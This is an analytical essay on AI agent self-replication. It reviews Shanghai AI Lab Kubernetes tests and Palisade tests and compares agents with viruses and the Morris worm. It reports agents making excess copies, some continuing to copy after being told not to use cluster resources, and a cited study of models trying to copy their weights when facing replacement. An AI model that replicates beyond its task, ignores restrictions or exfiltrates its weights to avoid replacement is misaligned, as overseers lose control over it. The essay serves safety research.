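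An agent copies itself as a means if it makes copies because they help with something else, and would stop if they no longer helped. One can test for this by changing the task and observing whether the copying changes accordingly. The definition applies whether or not the agent has desires or experiences.

### Is copying fixed in the program?

The classical definitions seem to assume that a program's text settles whether it copies itself, whereas an agent may copy itself, decline to, or stop. The argument goes as follows:

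1. Classical definitions classify a text by what happens when its host runs it. A quine prints itself, every member of a viral set makes the machine write another member, and von Neumann's controller runs the constructor and then the copier.
2. If the copying depends on circumstances, the text says which. An infected program in Adleman's theory may infect others only in some states of the system. In the early 1970s, according to Sipper, John Case studied machines whose lines eventually end in a sterile descendant, but their design determines when that happens.
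3. An agent's files need not contain any written rule about copying. The same weights and harness can lead to copying under one task and not under another.
4. An agent's files therefore do not settle whether it copies itself. One also has to specify its task and its situation.

The evidence for the third step includes refusals. In the Palisade tests, GPT-5.1 refused in 42 of 127 runs, while Claude Opus 4 refused in none of its 36. A conventional worm cannot refuse the person who releases it unless its author programmed it to.

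The main objection is that an agent is still an ordinary program. Its weights, harness, prompt and random seed (the number from which the software generates its random choices) together form one long text. Given the same inputs from outside, the agent will do the same thing every time, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Nobody wrote a rule about copying, but training may have put one into the weights, where it would still be part of the program even if spread over 27 billion numbers.

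This objection is correct, so much of the older theory still applies. Kleene's theorem holds for the combined text, and so does the proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will copy itself. The objection also shows that agents are subject to the theory of computation even though they respond flexibly.

But the agent copies only part of the combined text. Suppose an agent runs with seed 7 and installs its weights, harness and prompt on a second machine. The new agent starts with seed 12, and with that seed it may refuse the task. The program that includes seed 7 has therefore not copied itself, and the parts it did copy do not determine whether the copying will continue.

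An agent differs from a virus in how its copying responds to changes in its task. Randomness alone does not distinguish them, because a virus could also flip a coin before each infection. A chess program's code and the position determine every move it makes, but looking for winning moves is a better way to predict its next move than working through the code. If an agent copies itself as a means to complete its task, knowing the task helps predict its copying in the same way. The objection accounts for what the agent does in a given run, but it does not provide this kind of prediction.

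### Tests in which nobody asked for copies

Most of the evidence on unrequested copying comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) first described one test, and *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, September 2025) presented that test along with a second. An update of the July report under the same title (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) described the second test in more detail. The success rates match across these publications, so they appear to describe one set of experiments rather than three.

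Each agent ran as a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers with software that keeps a chosen number of copies of each program running. The agent could change that number with one command. The researchers tested 21 model versions and ran each one ten times in each scenario.

In the load scenario, the agent had to keep its response time and request queue within a healthy range. The researchers simulated a surge in traffic by raising the reported response time from 50 to 150. Three copies were enough to handle the surge. In the reduction scenario, the agent had to keep its service available while an automatic process gradually removed copies.

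In each scenario, 18 of the 21 versions made at least one copy in at least one run. The results for five of them were:

| Model | Load: made a copy | Load: made too many | Reduction: made a copy | Reduction: made too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
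| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Their figures support this if "uncontrolled" means making more copies than the task needed. In at least one scenario, 14 of the 21 versions made more copies than needed in half or more of their runs.

The Claude models' results changed sharply between scenarios, which suggests that a model does not have a fixed tendency to copy itself. The apparent improvement in Qwen2.5-72B is less reliable. In one published run of the reduction scenario, it repeatedly asked for nine copies, yet its total of excess copies across all ten runs is zero. The researchers seem not to have counted copies in the agent's original group.

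Ten runs are also too few to show that a model never makes too many copies. If it did so a quarter of the time, there would still be about a 6% chance that it wouldn't happen in any of the ten runs.

### Did the task imply copying?

The prompts contained no instruction for the agents to copy themselves, but the tasks strongly suggested it. In the July report, the agent was instructed to begin by reading a manual of Kubernetes operations. Adding copies is a standard response to heavy traffic in Kubernetes, which has an ordinary program, the autoscaler, that does it automatically. To complete the load task, an agent had to reach at least three copies, and in the reduction scenario it had to start a separate group of copies. The researchers' criterion for success therefore required the behaviour they were testing for.

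The high rates of copying therefore mostly show that the agents could do a system administrator's job. Zhang and colleagues accept that copying is a legitimate solution to the load problem, so they focus on excess copies.

Excess copies are better evidence of a problem, but they don't necessarily show a tendency to spread. The prompt did not say how many copies were enough. In one run, Qwen3-8B made copies of a different service that the researchers had added as a distraction. In another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started a new group of copies that worked, then checked the original group, found it still shrinking, and started another. In both runs, the model seems to have misjudged the state of the system.

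Models that reasoned before acting made somewhat fewer of these mistakes. In the load scenario, Qwen3-8B made too many copies in five of ten runs with reasoning and seven of ten without. Qwen3-32B did so in eight of ten runs with reasoning and all ten without. A difference of two runs in ten is weak evidence, though it was in the same direction for both models.

The most informative test added a restriction to the load task, that the agent was "not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources". Copies use such resources, so an agent that followed this instruction should have stopped making them. The researchers tested four models:

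| Model | Made a copy, original task | Made a copy, with the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped copying altogether, but their figures show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every run. Shanghai AI Lab calls this conservative because the model never made more copies than the task required, which is a strange description given that the instruction ruled out any copies. The instruction was confusing, however, since even a single running agent uses some of the cluster's resources, and there was no obvious way to restore the service without using more.

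When the researchers also warned that an agent would be replaced if it failed, o4-mini made copies in three runs instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results give some support to the claim that agents copy themselves as a means to an end. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, adding one clause to the prompt stopped most or all of the copying, with no change to the weights or the harness. But all 21 versions date from mid-2025 or earlier. Liu and colleagues tested newer models for other risks, but their self-replication results cover the same older ones.

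### Five cases

The three questions give different answers for each of these replicators:

| Replicator | Whose machinery does the copying? | Does a person step in? | Whose goal does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological virus | Mostly the cell's | No | Nobody's |
| Langton's loop | The loop's, with much help from the grid's rule | Only to start it | Langton's, as a demonstration |
| Morris worm | Its own code, using the infected computers' software | Only to release it | Its author's |
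| Agent told to spread | Its own model and harness, using standard tools | Only to give the prompt | The prompt writer's |
| Agent with a workload target | Mostly the cluster's | Only to set the task | The user's, while the copies help |

A biological virus's copying can respond to circumstances without serving any further task. Some viruses that infect bacteria stay dormant in the cell's DNA and start to multiply when something damages that DNA. Natural selection explains this response, though it looks like a decision.

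Langton's loop also responds to circumstances by no longer reproducing when it runs out of room, but its signals and the grid's rule completely determine this response. Sipper mentions a later loop, by James Reggia and colleagues, that has only five cells, so the rule must determine an even larger share of how it reproduces.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released his worm in November 1988, and it spread to several thousand computers on the early internet. The worm was supposed to limit itself by checking whether a computer already had a copy. But Morris had programmed about one copy in seven to keep running anyway, so copies accumulated and slowed many machines until they were almost unusable. The extra copies did not help Morris, just as those in the Shanghai tests did not help the user. Morris had written the number that caused the worm's excess, but no one had written such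 a number for the agents, whose excess copies came from the model's response to the task.

Like the Morris worm, an agent told to spread serves someone else's goal, but the agent may refuse. If it complies, it can pass the prompt to its copies, as the agents in the Palisade chain did. The copies may then keep serving that goal after the person who wrote the prompt has abandoned it.

The agent with a workload target comes closest to copying itself by choice, but it supplies the least of its own copying mechanism. It decides when to make copies and how many, and the cluster's software makes them. For models available only through an API, the copies did not include the weights.

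None of the five copies itself for a goal of its own. An agent would show evidence of such a goal if it kept copying itself when doing so no longer served any task it had been given. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning they would be replaced. The Shanghai tests cannot show whether the agents had such a goal, because the agents always had a task that copies could help with.

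A better test would offer the agent another way to meet its target, such as a setting that lets one copy handle more requests. An agent that made copies only to meet the target, and that understood the setting, should often use the setting instead. It should also remove extra copies once traffic returned to normal. Zhang and colleagues describe this removal as part of the load task, but they told the agent in the prompt that the task was complete as soon as the service recovered, and they did not measure whether it removed any copies afterwards.
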